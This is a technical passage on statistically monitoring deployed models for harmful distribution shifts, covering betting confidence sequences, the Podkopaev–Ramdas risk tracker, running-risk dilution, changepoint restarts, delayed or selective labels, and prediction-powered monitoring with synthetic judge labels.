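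$$1\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[E_\tau]\ \ge\ \frac1\alpha\,\Pr\left(E_t\ge 1/\alpha\ \text{for some } t\le n\right).$$

The probability on the right is therefore at most $\alpha$ for every $n$, and letting $n$ go to infinity gives the result. The result does not depend on how many times the data are checked, so a user can check after every outcome or once a month, and can stop for any reason.

The inequality is slightly loose, mainly because of the same jumps past the threshold. In the example, the actual false alarm probability is about 3% when the harm rate is exactly 5%.

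Bounding the probability that a false alarm ever happens makes the test slower to detect a later shift. Suppose the model has a harm rate of 3% for its first 100 outcomes and 20% after that. By the time of the shift, the bettor's log wealth has fallen to about −12.5, so the alarm takes roughly 111 further outcomes instead of 21. Smaller bets in the good period would reduce this delay but not remove it. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) detects shifts faster by using a weaker guarantee, which limits how often false alarms happen, for example to about one in every 1,000 steps.

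### Confidence sequences

The test above gives an answer for one limit, 5%. Users often want to know how high the risk is, and they can find out by playing many games at once. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas run a separate game against every possible mean $m$ between 0 and 1, and at each time $t$ they keep the set $C_t$ of all values against which the bettor's wealth is still below $1/\alpha$. The sets $C_1,C_2,\dots$ form a confidence sequence, which means that the true mean $\mu$ satisfies

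$$\Pr\left(\mu\in C_t\ \text{for all } t\right)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

The set excludes $\mu$ only if the bettor's wealth in the game against $\mu$ reaches the rejection threshold, and Ville's inequality limits the probability that this ever happens to $\alpha$. The guarantee doesn't depend on the games against other values, so playing infinitely many of them requires no correction.

An ordinary confidence interval guarantees only that $\Pr(\mu\in C_t)\ge1-\alpha$ for each $t$ separately. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) notes that it differs from a confidence sequence only in having "for all $t$" outside the probability rather than inside it.

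Suppose that 10 of the first 50 outcomes are harmful, and that the bettor aimed every bet at a rate of 20%. The bettor then has at least 20 against every harm rate below 8.8%, so 8.8% is a lower bound at the 95% level. The ordinary formula, which allows only one look, would give 10.7%. The 8.8% bound is lower because it must hold whenever the user chooses to look. Howard and colleagues found that one of their sequences gives intervals less than twice as wide as the one-look interval, over sample sizes spanning five orders of magnitude.

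This kind of lower bound is also enough to test for harm, since the user can raise an alarm once the bound exceeds the acceptable risk. Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk tracker works this way.

### Hoeffding, empirical-Bernstein and betting bounds

Confidence sequences for losses between 0 and 1 come in several types, and one can write each as a game with its own multiplier. For a loss $X$, a candidate mean $m$ and a bet of size $\lambda$, the multipliers are:

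- Hoeffding: $\exp\left(\lambda(X-m)-\lambda^2/8\right)$
- empirical-Bernstein: $\exp\left(\lambda(X-m)-(X-\hat\mu)^2\,[-\ln(1-\lambda)-\lambda]\right)$, where $\hat\mu$ is a prediction of $X$, usually the average of the earlier losses
- betting: $1+\lambda(X-m)$

The Hoeffding bettor pays a fixed fee of $\lambda^2/8$ per round, which is large enough to cover the most variable losses possible, where half are 0 and half are 1. When losses vary less, the bettor overpays. For example, if the harm rate is exactly 5%, the game against 5% should be fair, but with $\lambda=1$ the Hoeffding bettor expects to lose 9% of their wealth per round.

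In the empirical-Bernstein game, the fee depends on how far each loss falls from its prediction, so it is small when losses are steady. The betting game has no fee and is exactly fair when $m$ is the true mean. It still adapts to the variance, because $\ln(1+x)$ is close to $x-x^2/2$ for small $x$, so variation in the losses lowers the logarithm of wealth by an amount that depends on the observed squared deviations.

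The table shows roughly how many outcomes each bettor needs to reach a wealth of 20 against a limit of 5%, calculated from these formulas with the best constant $\lambda$ in each case.

| Type of bound | True harm rate 20% | True harm rate 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 67 | 1,660 |
| Empirical-Bernstein | 68 | 620 |
| Betting | 21 | 370 |

Adapting to the variance does not help the empirical-Bernstein bettor with the large increase, because the penalty rises steeply for large bets, but it cuts the data needed for the small increase by more than half. Betting is fastest in both cases, and *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) still counts two of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's betting methods among the sharpest for bounded means. However, their bounds have no closed formula, so a computer has to search over values of $m$.

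*Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) adapts the normal approximation to continual checking. The resulting guarantee is only approximate, but it improves with the sample size. This is useful for quantities that have no exact bound. Losses between 0 and 1 do have exact bounds, so a monitor that tracks them doesn't need the approximation.

### When the risk drifts

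So far we have assumed that the true mean is constant. In deployment, the model's risk may change from week to week, so the natural quantity to bound is the running risk, which is the average risk over all time steps since monitoring began.

Betting with changing stakes can raise a false alarm when the null is about the running risk. Suppose that the harm rate is 0 for 300 outcomes and then 20% for 100, so the running risk peaks at 5% on the last outcome. A bettor stakes nothing on the first 300 outcomes and then uses the bet with multipliers 4.0 and 0.842. The bettor's log wealth will grow by about 14, which multiplies the wealth by over a million and makes an alarm almost certain. That alarm is false if the null is that the running risk stays at or below 5%, but correct if the null is that the risk is at most 5% at every step. Betting tests are valid for the second null even when the risk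 drifts, but a betting confidence sequence for the mean requires all the losses to have the same mean.

The problem arises because changing the stakes gives some time steps more weight than others. With a constant $\lambda$, every step counts equally, and the individual means add up to $t$ times the running mean. Howard and colleagues use this in their conjugate-mixture empirical-Bernstein bound, which averages over many games, each with its own constant $\lambda$, instead of varying $\lambda$ over time. The bound holds when the mean drifts, and it doesn't require the data to be independent or identically distributed.

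This freedom seems to loosen the bounds only a little. When Podkopaev and Ramdas compared lower bounds on data with a constant mean, the betting bound was tighter than the conjugate-mixture bound only for small samples. The conjugate-mixture bound requires numerical root-finding. Chugg and Ramdas (2025) avoid this in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* with an explicit formula, the tightest they know of for drifting means and samples of up to about a million.

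When the mean is constant, a value excluded from one set in the confidence sequence can be excluded from all later sets, which makes those sets smaller. Under drift, the average can return to a value that an earlier set correctly excluded, so the user has to rely on the current set alone.

### What the guarantee requires

The loss is bounded so that wealth never becomes negative. A bet that the risk is too high requires only that losses be at least 0, since the multiplier then cannot fall below $1-\lambda m$. Bets in the other direction, which give upper bounds on a risk, also require that losses be at most 1.

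The bettor must set each stake before seeing the outcome. Someone who could withdraw losing bets afterwards would quadruple their wealth with every harmful outcome and raise the alarm at the third one, whatever the harm rate. A team that removes outcomes from the record after seeing them causes a similar problem. The stake may depend on all earlier outcomes, but letting it depend on the current input changes what the test measures. For example, a bettor who bets only on patients over 80 is testing the risk for patients over 80.

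The argument requires only that the expected next loss, given the past, is within the limit, so the losses need not be independent. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas note that even an adversary who sees the bets may choose the distribution of the next loss, provided that its mean stays the same. Independence ensures that the expected next loss, given the past, equals the model's risk.

A test can raise far too many false alarms if it treats repeated scores of the same patient as independent outcomes. Suppose a model harms 5% of patients, and the monitor scores each patient ten times in a row with the same result every time. The first harmed patient multiplies the bettor's wealth by $4^{10}$, about a million, which sets off the alarm if that patient is among the first seven. The chance of this is 30%, six times the promised false alarm rate. Averaging the ten scores into one loss per patient restores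 the guarantee, but leaves a tenth as many outcomes to bet on.

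## Tracking a model's risk when labels arrive

A confidence sequence gives a lower bound on a deployed model's risk that holds at every moment. The model's risk on the source distribution is also unknown, so Podkopaev and Ramdas detect a harmful shift by comparing a lower bound on the target risk with an upper bound on the source risk.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

Before release, the user chooses a loss, a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a false alarm rate $\delta$, and splits $\delta$ into $\delta_S$ for the source and $\delta_T$ for the target. Podkopaev and Ramdas usually split it evenly.

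1. Run the model on a holdout, meaning labeled source examples that played no part in its training. From the losses, compute an upper bound $U_S$ that is at least $R_S$ with probability at least $1-\delta_S$.
2. Set the alarm line at $U_S+\varepsilon$.
3. After release, whenever a label arrives, compute the loss and update a lower bound $L_t$ on the target risk. With probability at least $1-\delta_T$, this bound must be correct at all times $t$.
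4. Raise an alarm as soon as $L_t>U_S+\varepsilon$.

The user looks at the holdout only once, so an ordinary confidence bound suffices for $U_S$, and only the target needs a confidence sequence. For a relative tolerance, the alarm threshold is $(1+\varepsilon)U_S$. For a fixed ceiling, the user needs no holdout and can use all of $\delta$ for the target.

The proof of the guarantee is short. Suppose that the shift is benign and that both bounds are correct. Then at every time $t$,

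$$L_t\ \le\ R_T\ \le\ R_S+\varepsilon\ \le\ U_S+\varepsilon,$$

and the alarm stays silent. A false alarm is possible only if at least one bound is wrong. The probability of that is at most the sum of the two separate probabilities, so

$$\Pr(\text{a false alarm ever happens})\le\delta_S+\delta_T=\delta.$$

This argument doesn't depend on the type of shift, or on whether the two bounds fail independently of each other.

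The two errors have different consequences, though. If the holdout contained unusually easy examples, the alarm line is too low for as long as the model is in use. Restarting the monitor after a false alarm would not fix this, and the user would need a new holdout.

### The price of an uncertain baseline

The upper bound on the source risk acts as a second, hidden tolerance. With $n$ holdout examples, Hoeffding's inequality puts it above the observed average by

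$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta_S)}{2n}},$$

which is 0.043 for $n=1{,}000$ and $\delta_S=0.025$. A user who sets a tolerance of 0.05 therefore gets a test that, on average, can detect only increases of more than 0.093. The allowance of 0.025 mentioned earlier is smaller because Podkopaev and Ramdas used a bound that adapts to the variance of the losses.

Their main simulation uses the overlapping clouds from earlier, with a classifier built for a source in which class 1 makes up 25% of cases. The table, calculated for a tolerance of 0.05, shows how the allowance for the source risk changes the test. The last column assumes $\delta_T=0.025$ and the best constant bet.

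| Allowance for the source risk | Alarm line | Share of class 1 at which the risk reaches the line | Labels needed if the share is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (source risk known) | 17.7% | 44% | about 170 |
| 0.025 | 20.2% | 53% | about 380 |
| 0.043 | 22.0% | 60% | about 830 |

A shift to 50% of class 1 is harmful by the user's own definition, but with an allowance of 0.025 the test will usually miss it, however many target labels arrive. The remedy is a larger holdout. Four times as many examples halve the Hoeffding allowance, whereas moving more of the error budget to the source hardly changes it. (With $\delta_S=0.04$ instead of 0.025, it falls only from 0.043 to 0.040.)

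### Experiments

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried 20 shares of class 1 between 10% and 90%. For each, they drew up to 2,000 labeled target points in batches of 50 and repeated the test 250 times. The tests with variance-adaptive bounds detected harmful shifts more often than the one with Hoeffding bounds and needed fewer labels. Betting bounds did best. The pattern was the same when they used the Brier score as the loss and tested for a relative increase of 10%.

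Another simulation shifted only the inputs. Half of the points originally lay around the origin and the rest on an arc to its right, so a straight line could separate the two classes. In the target, the arc became a full circle, and a straight line should get about a third of all points wrong. The test raised an alarm after only a small number of target points. The baseline was very uncertain because the holdout had just 100 examples, but the shift was large enough to detect anyway.

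For real images, they used betting bounds on the source and conjugate-mixture empirical-Bernstein bounds on the target. They trained a small network on clean handwritten digits and fed it batches of 50 clean or corrupted digits, with a tolerance of 0.10 and 50 runs per setting. Clean digits caused no visible decline. The harm from moving the digit, described earlier, appeared in all five separately trained networks, probably because none had seen shifted digits in training.

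The fog experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, and a network that was about 80.5% accurate. The researchers set aside 1,000 labeled images to choose the size of the model's sets of candidate labels, and another 1,000 to bound how often a set missed the right label. The tolerance was 0.05. Of the three levels of fog, only the strongest was consistently harmful, and the test still raised an alarm for it when the researchers aimed for sets that miss 5% of the time instead of 10%.

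They also ran a conformal test martingale, a betting test of whether the data still look like draws from a single distribution, on the overlapping clouds. If the harmful shift had already happened when monitoring began, the test didn't detect it, because all the data came from the same shifted distribution. When given 100 source points first, it detected the shift in only a small fraction of 50 runs. The test also has no source risk to compare with, so it behaved much the same when the share of class 1 rose gradually from 10% to 45%, which is nearly all benign, as when it rose from 50% to 85%, which is harmful.

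The Python library MAPIE implements the risk tracker, so engineers don't have to program it themselves. In its worked example, *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring*, the holdout data gives an upper bound of 0.080 on the error rate, and the alarm threshold is set 0.05 above that, at 0.130. On a stream of 800 labeled points, the monitor raises no alarm if nothing changes, and raises one soon after an abrupt change halfway through. It also detects a slow drift, but later.

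### Running risk and dilution

If the target keeps drifting, Podkopaev and Ramdas bound the running risk instead,

$$R_T^{(t)}=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X_i),Y_i)\right],$$

where each expectation is over the distribution at step $i$. The null hypothesis is that the running risk never exceeds $R_S+\varepsilon$, and the proof above works unchanged with $R_T^{(t)}$ in place of $R_T$.

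They tested this by raising the share of class 1 from 25% to 85%, adding ten percentage points every 200 observations. The test consistently detected the harmful rise, but the running risk lags far behind the current risk. By calculation, the current risk passes the tolerated 17.7% after 400 observations, while the running risk passes it only after about 950. The running risk reaches the alarm line of 20.2% after about 1,320 observations, and its lower bound reaches that line later still.

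The lag grows with the length of the good period. Suppose a model has a risk of 0.02 for its first 10,000 steps, the alarm line is 0.04, and the risk then jumps to 0.10. After $s$ more steps, the running risk is

$$\frac{10{,}000\times0.02+0.10\,s}{10{,}000+s},$$

which exceeds 0.04 only when $s$ is greater than about 3,333. By then the model has made about 333 errors since the jump, instead of the 67 expected at the old rate. In general, a good period of length $T$ at risk $r_0$, followed by a risk of $r_1$, delays the crossing of a line $c$ by

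$$s=T\,\frac{c-r_0}{r_1-c}.$$

After 100,000 good steps, the wait would be 33,333 steps. Short failures may never show up. For example, after the first 10,000 steps, the model could get 200 outputs in a row wrong and still have a running risk of 0.039.

A tighter confidence bound can't fix this, because the true running risk stays below the threshold the whole time, so an alarm would count as false. Most of Podkopaev and Ramdas's experiments avoid the problem because the shift is present from the first target observation.

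### Testing the risk at every step

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) change the null hypothesis in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*. They test whether the expected loss, given the past, stays at or below a fixed ceiling $c$ at every step. They use the betting test from the previous section, which is valid for this null even if the data drift or are not independent. The test requires only that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that a label arrive after each decision. To compare with the source instead of a fixed ceiling, one can set $c=U_S+\varepsilon$ and add $\delta_S$ to the false alarm rate, as before.

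Which null is better depends on what the user cares about. Suppose a model has a risk of 2% on weekdays and 6% at weekends. If the ceiling is 4%, the model violates the every-step null each weekend, but its weekly average of 3.1% is below the ceiling. That may be acceptable for an online shop but probably isn't for a hospital.

The new null allows an earlier alarm but doesn't guarantee one. In the example with 10,000 good steps, a bettor who makes a constant bet aimed at a risk of 0.10 loses most of their wealth before the jump. Winning it back takes about 13,500 steps, four times the delay of the running risk. Timans and colleagues show that with constant bets, the worst-case delay grows in proportion to the number of steps before the change.

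Their own bets depend on past losses and are zero while the average past loss is below the ceiling. This protects the bettor's wealth in the good period. But if the average covers all past losses, the low losses from that period again dilute the later ones, and the bettor in the example would stake nothing for about 3,333 steps after the jump. They therefore also tried a sliding window, which uses only recent losses.

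In one experiment, the model had to flag images outside its usual classes, and the share of such images rose in steps. The researchers simultaneously monitored many cutoffs for flagging an image, with a ceiling of 0.10 on the error rate and a permitted false alarm rate of 10% for each cutoff. Over 50 trials, the table gives the average delay in steps and the percentage of cutoffs whose false alarm rate was above 10%.

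| Method | Delay, all past losses | Cutoffs with too many false alarms | Delay, window of 50 | Cutoffs with too many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average above the ceiling | 408 | 4% | 77 | 71% |
| Betting | 563 | 0% | 349 | 0% |
| Empirical-Bernstein | 807 | 0% | 833 | 0% |

Betting was the fastest method that kept false alarms under control. This was also true for satellite photographs from 2013–2017, with a classifier trained on photographs from 2002–2012, and for sensor data from a ship's gas turbine as it wore out. On the turbine data, a window of 200 cut the betting test's average delay from 1,416 steps to 419, which suggests that old losses had been limiting the bets.

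What Timans and colleagues label "running risk" is a plain average. The test of Podkopaev and Ramdas requires a lower confidence bound to cross the line, so the table doesn't compare the two tests directly. The guarantee applies to each cutoff separately, so it doesn't cover a user who keeps switching to whichever cutoff currently looks safe. A window can safely be used only to set the size of the bets. If the monitor also dropped old outcomes from the bettor's wealth, Ville's inequality would no longer apply.

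### Restarting the test

A test that began on the day of the shift would not be slowed by data from before it. Nobody knows that day in advance, but one can start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of them rejects. The statistician Gary Lorden analyzed this scheme in 1971. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe it as a way to turn their test into a changepoint detector, which detects changes in a stream of data, but they don't try it in their experiments.

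A test that restarts endlessly at the same threshold will usually raise a false alarm eventually. Changepoint detectors therefore have a different guarantee, on the average run length, which is the expected number of steps until a false alarm when there has been no change. They are also judged by their detection delay, the expected number of steps from the change to the alarm.

One can picture the restarts as a new bettor who joins the game before every step with a wealth of 1. In Lorden's scheme, the alarm goes off when any one bettor reaches $1/\alpha$. *E-detectors* (2022) adds up the wealth of all the bettors instead, which reaches the threshold sooner. If they all use the same multiplier $m_t$ at step $t$, their total wealth is

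$$S_t=(S_{t-1}+1)\,m_t,\qquad S_0=0.$$

When the risk is within the limit, the expected value of $m_t$ given the past is at most 1, so the expected total grows by at most 1 per step. At the time $\tau$ of the first false alarm, this gives

$$\frac1\alpha\le\mathbb{E}[S_\tau]\le\mathbb{E}[\tau].$$

The average run length is therefore at least $1/\alpha$. The same bound holds for Lorden's scheme, because no single bettor can be richer than all of them together. The monitor doesn't have to track each bettor separately, because the richest one's wealth follows the recursion $M_t=\max(M_{t-1},1)\,m_t$. This recursion is the CuSum procedure, which E. S. Page published in 1954.

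In the running example, take $\alpha=1/100{,}000$, so that false alarms are at least 100,000 steps apart on average. A bettor who joins at the jump and bets on a risk of 0.10 gains about 0.0335 in log wealth per step, and needs

$$\frac{\ln 100{,}000}{0.0335}\approx 340$$

steps to raise the alarm, compared with more than 3,333 for the running risk.

Lorden also proved that, for very small $\alpha$, any detector's worst-case delay is at least about $\ln(1/\alpha)$ divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions after and before the change. This divergence is the average log likelihood ratio per observation, so it measures how quickly evidence can build up. For losses of 0 or 1 whose risk rises from 0.04 to 0.10, the limit is the same 340 steps. If the risk rose from 0.02 instead, it would be about 137. The tolerance accounts for the difference, because a detector that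 must ignore any risk up to 0.04 can't use 0.02 as its baseline.

The choice of $\alpha$ should reflect the amount of traffic. With 1,000 labeled outputs a day, an average run length of 1,000 steps could mean a false alarm every day. Reducing this to one false alarm a year requires $\alpha\approx1/365{,}000$, which lengthens the delay only slightly because the delay depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$. There is also a one-time risk that the source bound $U_S$ is wrong, and the average run length is guaranteed only if it is correct.

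Shekhar and Ramdas run one confidence sequence forward from the start of monitoring and, at every step, build a second one backward from the present. They raise an alarm when the two no longer overlap. To detect harmful shifts, they compare an upper bound on the earlier risk with a lower bound on the recent risk. The bound on the detection delay does not grow with the length of the period before the shift, and the average run length is at least $1/(2\alpha)-3/2$. In one simulated run with $\alpha=0.01$, the mean of the data rose from 0.4 to 0.6 after 800 steps, and the alarm came 63 steps later.

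This method needs no holdout because it learns the normal risk during deployment. But if the model was already harmful on the first day, the method treats that harm as normal. The version for harmful shifts also has no tolerance, so any rise in risk counts as harmful. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) adds a tolerance to changepoint detection by looking only for changes that make a deployed decision worse than the best available one by more than a set amount.

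Backward sequences also usually require independent data. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, drop this requirement by starting a new forward sequence at every step, and raise the guaranteed average run length to $1/\alpha$. They also show how to keep the stronger guarantee that the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. To do this, they allow the test that starts at step $n$ a false-alarm probability of only $6\alpha/(\pi^2n^2)$. In the running example with $\alpha=0.05$, a test that starts at the jump then needs about 650 steps. That is twice the delay with ordinary restarts but a fifth of the delay from dilution alone, so users who want a lifetime guarantee don't have to settle for the running risk.

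The guaranteed average run length can be far shorter than the actual one. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, applied the restarted forward sequences to models that predict which US mortgages borrowers will pay off early. Xu monitored how strongly early repayment tracked the models' scores, rather than the models' risk, and the guaranteed average run length was 20 months. But in simulations of 116 months without any change, only 4.1% of runs for one model and 1.6% for another raised an alarm.

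### Labels that arrive late

Podkopaev and Ramdas note that their test also works when labels arrive late. If every label is delayed by the same amount, the false alarm guarantee still holds, but the alarm comes later. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes the wait as a blind period, during which operators can rely only on proxies.

The delay before labels arrive can matter far more than the choice of test. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a day and learns after 90 days whether each decision was right. If the risk jumps from 0.02 to 0.10, a restarted test needs about 340 labels, or eight hours' worth of loans. By the time the first of those labels arrives, the lender has made 90,000 decisions and about 7,200 more errors than usual. Getting labels sooner could speed up detection by weeks, compared with a few hours for a better test.

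Delays that depend on the outcome cause a more serious problem. Suppose the loss is 1 if an approved borrower defaults within a year, and 0 otherwise. The lender learns of defaults as they happen, but can confirm a good loan only after the full year. Every label that arrives in the first months is therefore a default, so a monitor that uses labels in the order they arrive will almost certainly raise a false alarm.

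The simplest solution is to wait a full year for every loan and process the loans in the order of approval. A faster one is to process each loan after three months, counting a known default as 1 and everything else as 0. This provisional loss is never higher than the final one, so a lower bound on its mean is also a lower bound on the risk, and the proof still holds. However, the faster test has less power. If a third of defaults happen in the first three months, the true risk has to exceed 12% before the provisional risk exceeds an alarm line of 4%.

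The lender could regain power by applying the three-month rule to the holdout as well and adjusting the tolerance to match. But the test would then track early defaults, so it could raise an alarm if borrowers began to default sooner, even if the one-year risk had not changed.

### Labels for only some of the outputs

The guarantee covers only the losses that enter the test. If the operator labels a random tenth of the outputs, the labeled outputs have the same mean loss as the rest, so the test remains valid but needs ten times as many outputs to reach a conclusion. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) extends this approach to cases where labels are scarce.

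A monitor can raise false alarms when an output's chance of getting a label depends on its loss. Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time, and users report half of the errors but confirm only 5% of the correct answers. Errors then make up 34% of the labeled outputs, and a monitor that treats these outputs as a random sample will soon raise a false alarm. It may raise another when the company makes its feedback button bigger. As with late labels, the operator can count every output without a label as a loss of 0. The average loss is then 2.5%, which is below the true 5% but safe for a test that needs only a lower bound.

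Sometimes a model's predictions determine which labels arrive. A lender, for example, gets no labels for the applicants it rejects. Suppose it approves 60% of applicants and is wrong about 5% of those it approves and 10% of those it rejects. Its overall risk is 7%. If a shift raises the error rate among rejected applicants to 40%, the overall risk rises to 19%, but the labels the lender receives will not show the increase.

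Counting the missing losses as 0 keeps false alarms under control here too, but leaves the test with little power to detect a rise in risk, because the labels are compatible with any overall risk from 3% to 43%. The lender could validly test a narrower claim by monitoring only the risk among approved applicants and comparing it with the risk for the same group in the holdout. To learn about applicants the model rejects, the lender would have to approve a few of them at random, with a known probability, and accept some financial losses to get their labels.

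## Monitoring with only a few labels

When a monitor labels only a random tenth of a model's outputs, a second model can guess the labels of the rest. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues use these guesses to speed up the test, and the false alarm guarantee holds even if the guesses are bad.

### Correcting the synthetic labels

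At each time step, the monitor receives $n$ outputs with true labels and $N$ outputs without, where $N$ is usually much larger. A labeling model produces a synthetic label for all of them, including those that already have a true one. Write $\ell$ for the loss computed from a true label and $\tilde\ell$ for the loss computed from a synthetic label. The estimate of the risk at step $t$ is

$$\hat R_t=\frac{\eta_t}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde\ell_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i-\eta_t\tilde\ell_i\right).$$

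The first sum runs over the unlabeled outputs and the second over the labeled ones. The reliance weight $\eta_t\ge0$ sets how much the synthetic labels count. When $\eta_t=0$, the estimate is the plain average of the true losses.

Suppose a batch has 100 unlabeled and 10 labeled outputs, and the weight is 1. According to the synthetic labels, the model was wrong on 12 of the 100 unlabeled outputs, an estimated risk of 0.12. The model was wrong on two of the ten labeled outputs, but the synthetic labels show only one error. They understate the risk by 0.10 on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate would be 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.21.

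The estimate is unbiased however poor the labeling model is. If $s$ is the expected synthetic loss at step $t$ and $R_t$ is the true risk, the expected value of the estimate is

$$\eta_t s+R_t-\eta_t s=R_t.$$

The two terms in $s$ cancel on average because the labeled and unlabeled outputs come from the same distribution. If the labeling model marks every output as wrong, all its synthetic losses are 1, so the terms cancel exactly and add no error. A model that assigns labels at random adds noise that averages to zero.

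The cancellation also requires the operator to fix the weight before seeing the current batch. Take a model with a true risk of 10% and a labeling model that flags 12.5% of its outputs as errors. If there is one label per step and a large number of unlabeled outputs, an operator who computes the estimate with weights 0 and 1 and keeps the higher one will get 21% on average. The weight may depend on earlier batches, and Zhang and colleagues set it from the last 60 steps by estimating the value that minimizes the variance,

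$$\eta^*=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\ell,\tilde\ell)}{(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(\tilde\ell)}.$$

They then run the same test of the running risk as with full labels, using these estimates in place of the losses, with the same guarantee on false alarms. Without the few true labels, they couldn't tell a rise in errors from a change in the labeling model's mistakes, and the guarantee would need an assumption about those mistakes.

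### The price of a wider range

The bound requires values between 0 and 1. A loss meets this requirement, but the corrected estimate can range from $-\eta$ to $1+\eta$, so one has to compress it by a factor of $1+2\eta$. This also shrinks the gap between the risk and the alarm line. Synthetic labels speed up the test only if they reduce the variance enough to make up for the smaller gap.

The table shows the trade-off for a model with a risk of 10%, one label and 15 unlabeled outputs per step, and $\delta_T=0.025$. It gives the approximate number of labels before an alarm, calculated from the paper's delay formula with the best constant bet in each case. The "good" labeling model catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct outputs. The "random" one flags outputs without regard to whether they are wrong.

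| Synthetic labels | Weight | Alarm line at 4% | Alarm line at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 260 | 1,900 |
| Good | 0.58 | 260 | 1,440 |
| Good | 0.30 | 240 | 1,490 |
| Random | 1 | 660 | 4,500 |

The weight of 0.58 minimizes the variance, cutting it by 43%. When the risk is far above the alarm line, the wider range cancels this gain entirely, and a smaller weight does slightly better. When the risk is only a little above the line, the test needs so much data that variance matters most, and the synthetic labels save about a quarter of the true ones. Random labels at full weight more than double the delay, but they don't cause false alarms. (The method compresses by the largest weight it permits, so a generous maximum slows the test even while the actual weight is low.)

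Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this type can use its verdicts to reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. That result is about estimating a score from a fixed sample, and monitoring needs additional labels because of the wider range. A company that monitors its best model with its second-best one should therefore not expect to save more than half of its labels.

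### Experiments

In their image and language model experiments, Zhang and colleagues used one label and 15 unlabeled inputs per step and allowed a total false alarm rate of 25%, which is high. They compared their method with the fully supervised test, which received the same labels but no unlabeled inputs, and with an unsupervised monitor that had no labels from deployment.

In the image experiment, they gradually added noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs and used a much deeper network to supply the synthetic labels. The true risk passed the tolerated level at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, the supervised monitor raised one at about step 800, and the unsupervised monitor raised none during the experiment.

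The deployed network can also label its own outputs if the loss is the Brier score. This synthetic loss is higher when the network is less confident, so it carries some information about the network's errors. A loss of 0 or 1 would be useless here, because the network's labels always match its predictions and every synthetic loss would be 0. With self-made labels and the Brier score, the alarm came at about step 760, compared with 790 for the supervised test.

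In the language model experiment, the researchers monitored a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on questions from general, medical and common-sense benchmarks. The judge, another language model, supplied synthetic labels by answering the same questions rather than by scoring harm. From step 200, the researchers switched to questions that a larger Qwen model had got wrong. The risk passed the tolerated level at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with synthetic labels and 530 without. In runs without a harmful shift, the false alarm rate stayed below its target of 15%.

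The alarm came earlier with a better judge. When the weights adapted to past data, it came on average at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with the weakest judge, a Qwen model with three billion parameters. With the weight fixed at 1, the weakest judge's alarm came at step 528, barely earlier than with no judge. The way the researchers chose the hard questions may have disadvantaged the Qwen judges in particular, since related models tend to fail on the same questions.

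In the telecommunications experiment, a base station with 16 antennas decoded signals from a phone. The phone regularly sent "pilot" symbols that the station already knew, which served as true labels but took up capacity that could have carried data. As the direction of the signal drifted, the decoder made more errors. Each step used one pilot symbol and 32 ordinary symbols, and the decoder labeled its own outputs. The alarm again came earlier on average than in the supervised test.

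These gains are real but small. In the image experiment, about 11,400 synthetic labels saved 40 true ones, and in the language model experiment, about 7,500 saved 30. Using synthetic labels is worthwhile if a true label takes an hour of a specialist's time and a synthetic one costs a fraction of a cent. The method still tracks the running risk, so a long good period dilutes a later shift. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) instead uses corrected predictions in betting tests and applies those tests to changepoint detection, which can avoid the dilution.

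### Which outputs to label

The labeled outputs must be a random sample of the stream. Suppose that 20% of a chatbot's conversations are not in English, and that a judge wrongly flags a fifth of the harmless ones among them. If the human reviewers read only English, their labels can't correct this mistake, however many they provide, and it will raise the estimated harm rate by up to four percentage points. An operator who can get only one label a day could treat each day as one time step and label an output drawn at random from that day's outputs.

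The sample doesn't have to be uniform as long as the operator knows each output's probability of getting a label. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) proposed to label more often where the predictions are uncertain and to reweight the results. If an output gets a label with probability $\pi>0$, and $\xi$ is 1 when it does and 0 otherwise, the corrected loss is

$$Z=\tilde\ell+\frac{\xi}{\pi}\left(\ell-\tilde\ell\right).$$

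Since $\xi/\pi$ has expected value 1, the expected value of $Z$ is the expected true loss. An operator might label half of the outputs that the judge flags and 2% of the rest. If the judge flags 5% of outputs, this takes about 44 labels per 1,000 outputs. When a reviewer finds harm in an output that the judge didn't flag, the harm counts 50 times, because 49 similar outputs on average went unchecked. The operator must set $\pi$ before seeing the true label and draw $\xi$ at random. Reweighting can't correct the bias in a sample of user complaints, because nobody knows how likely each user was to complain.

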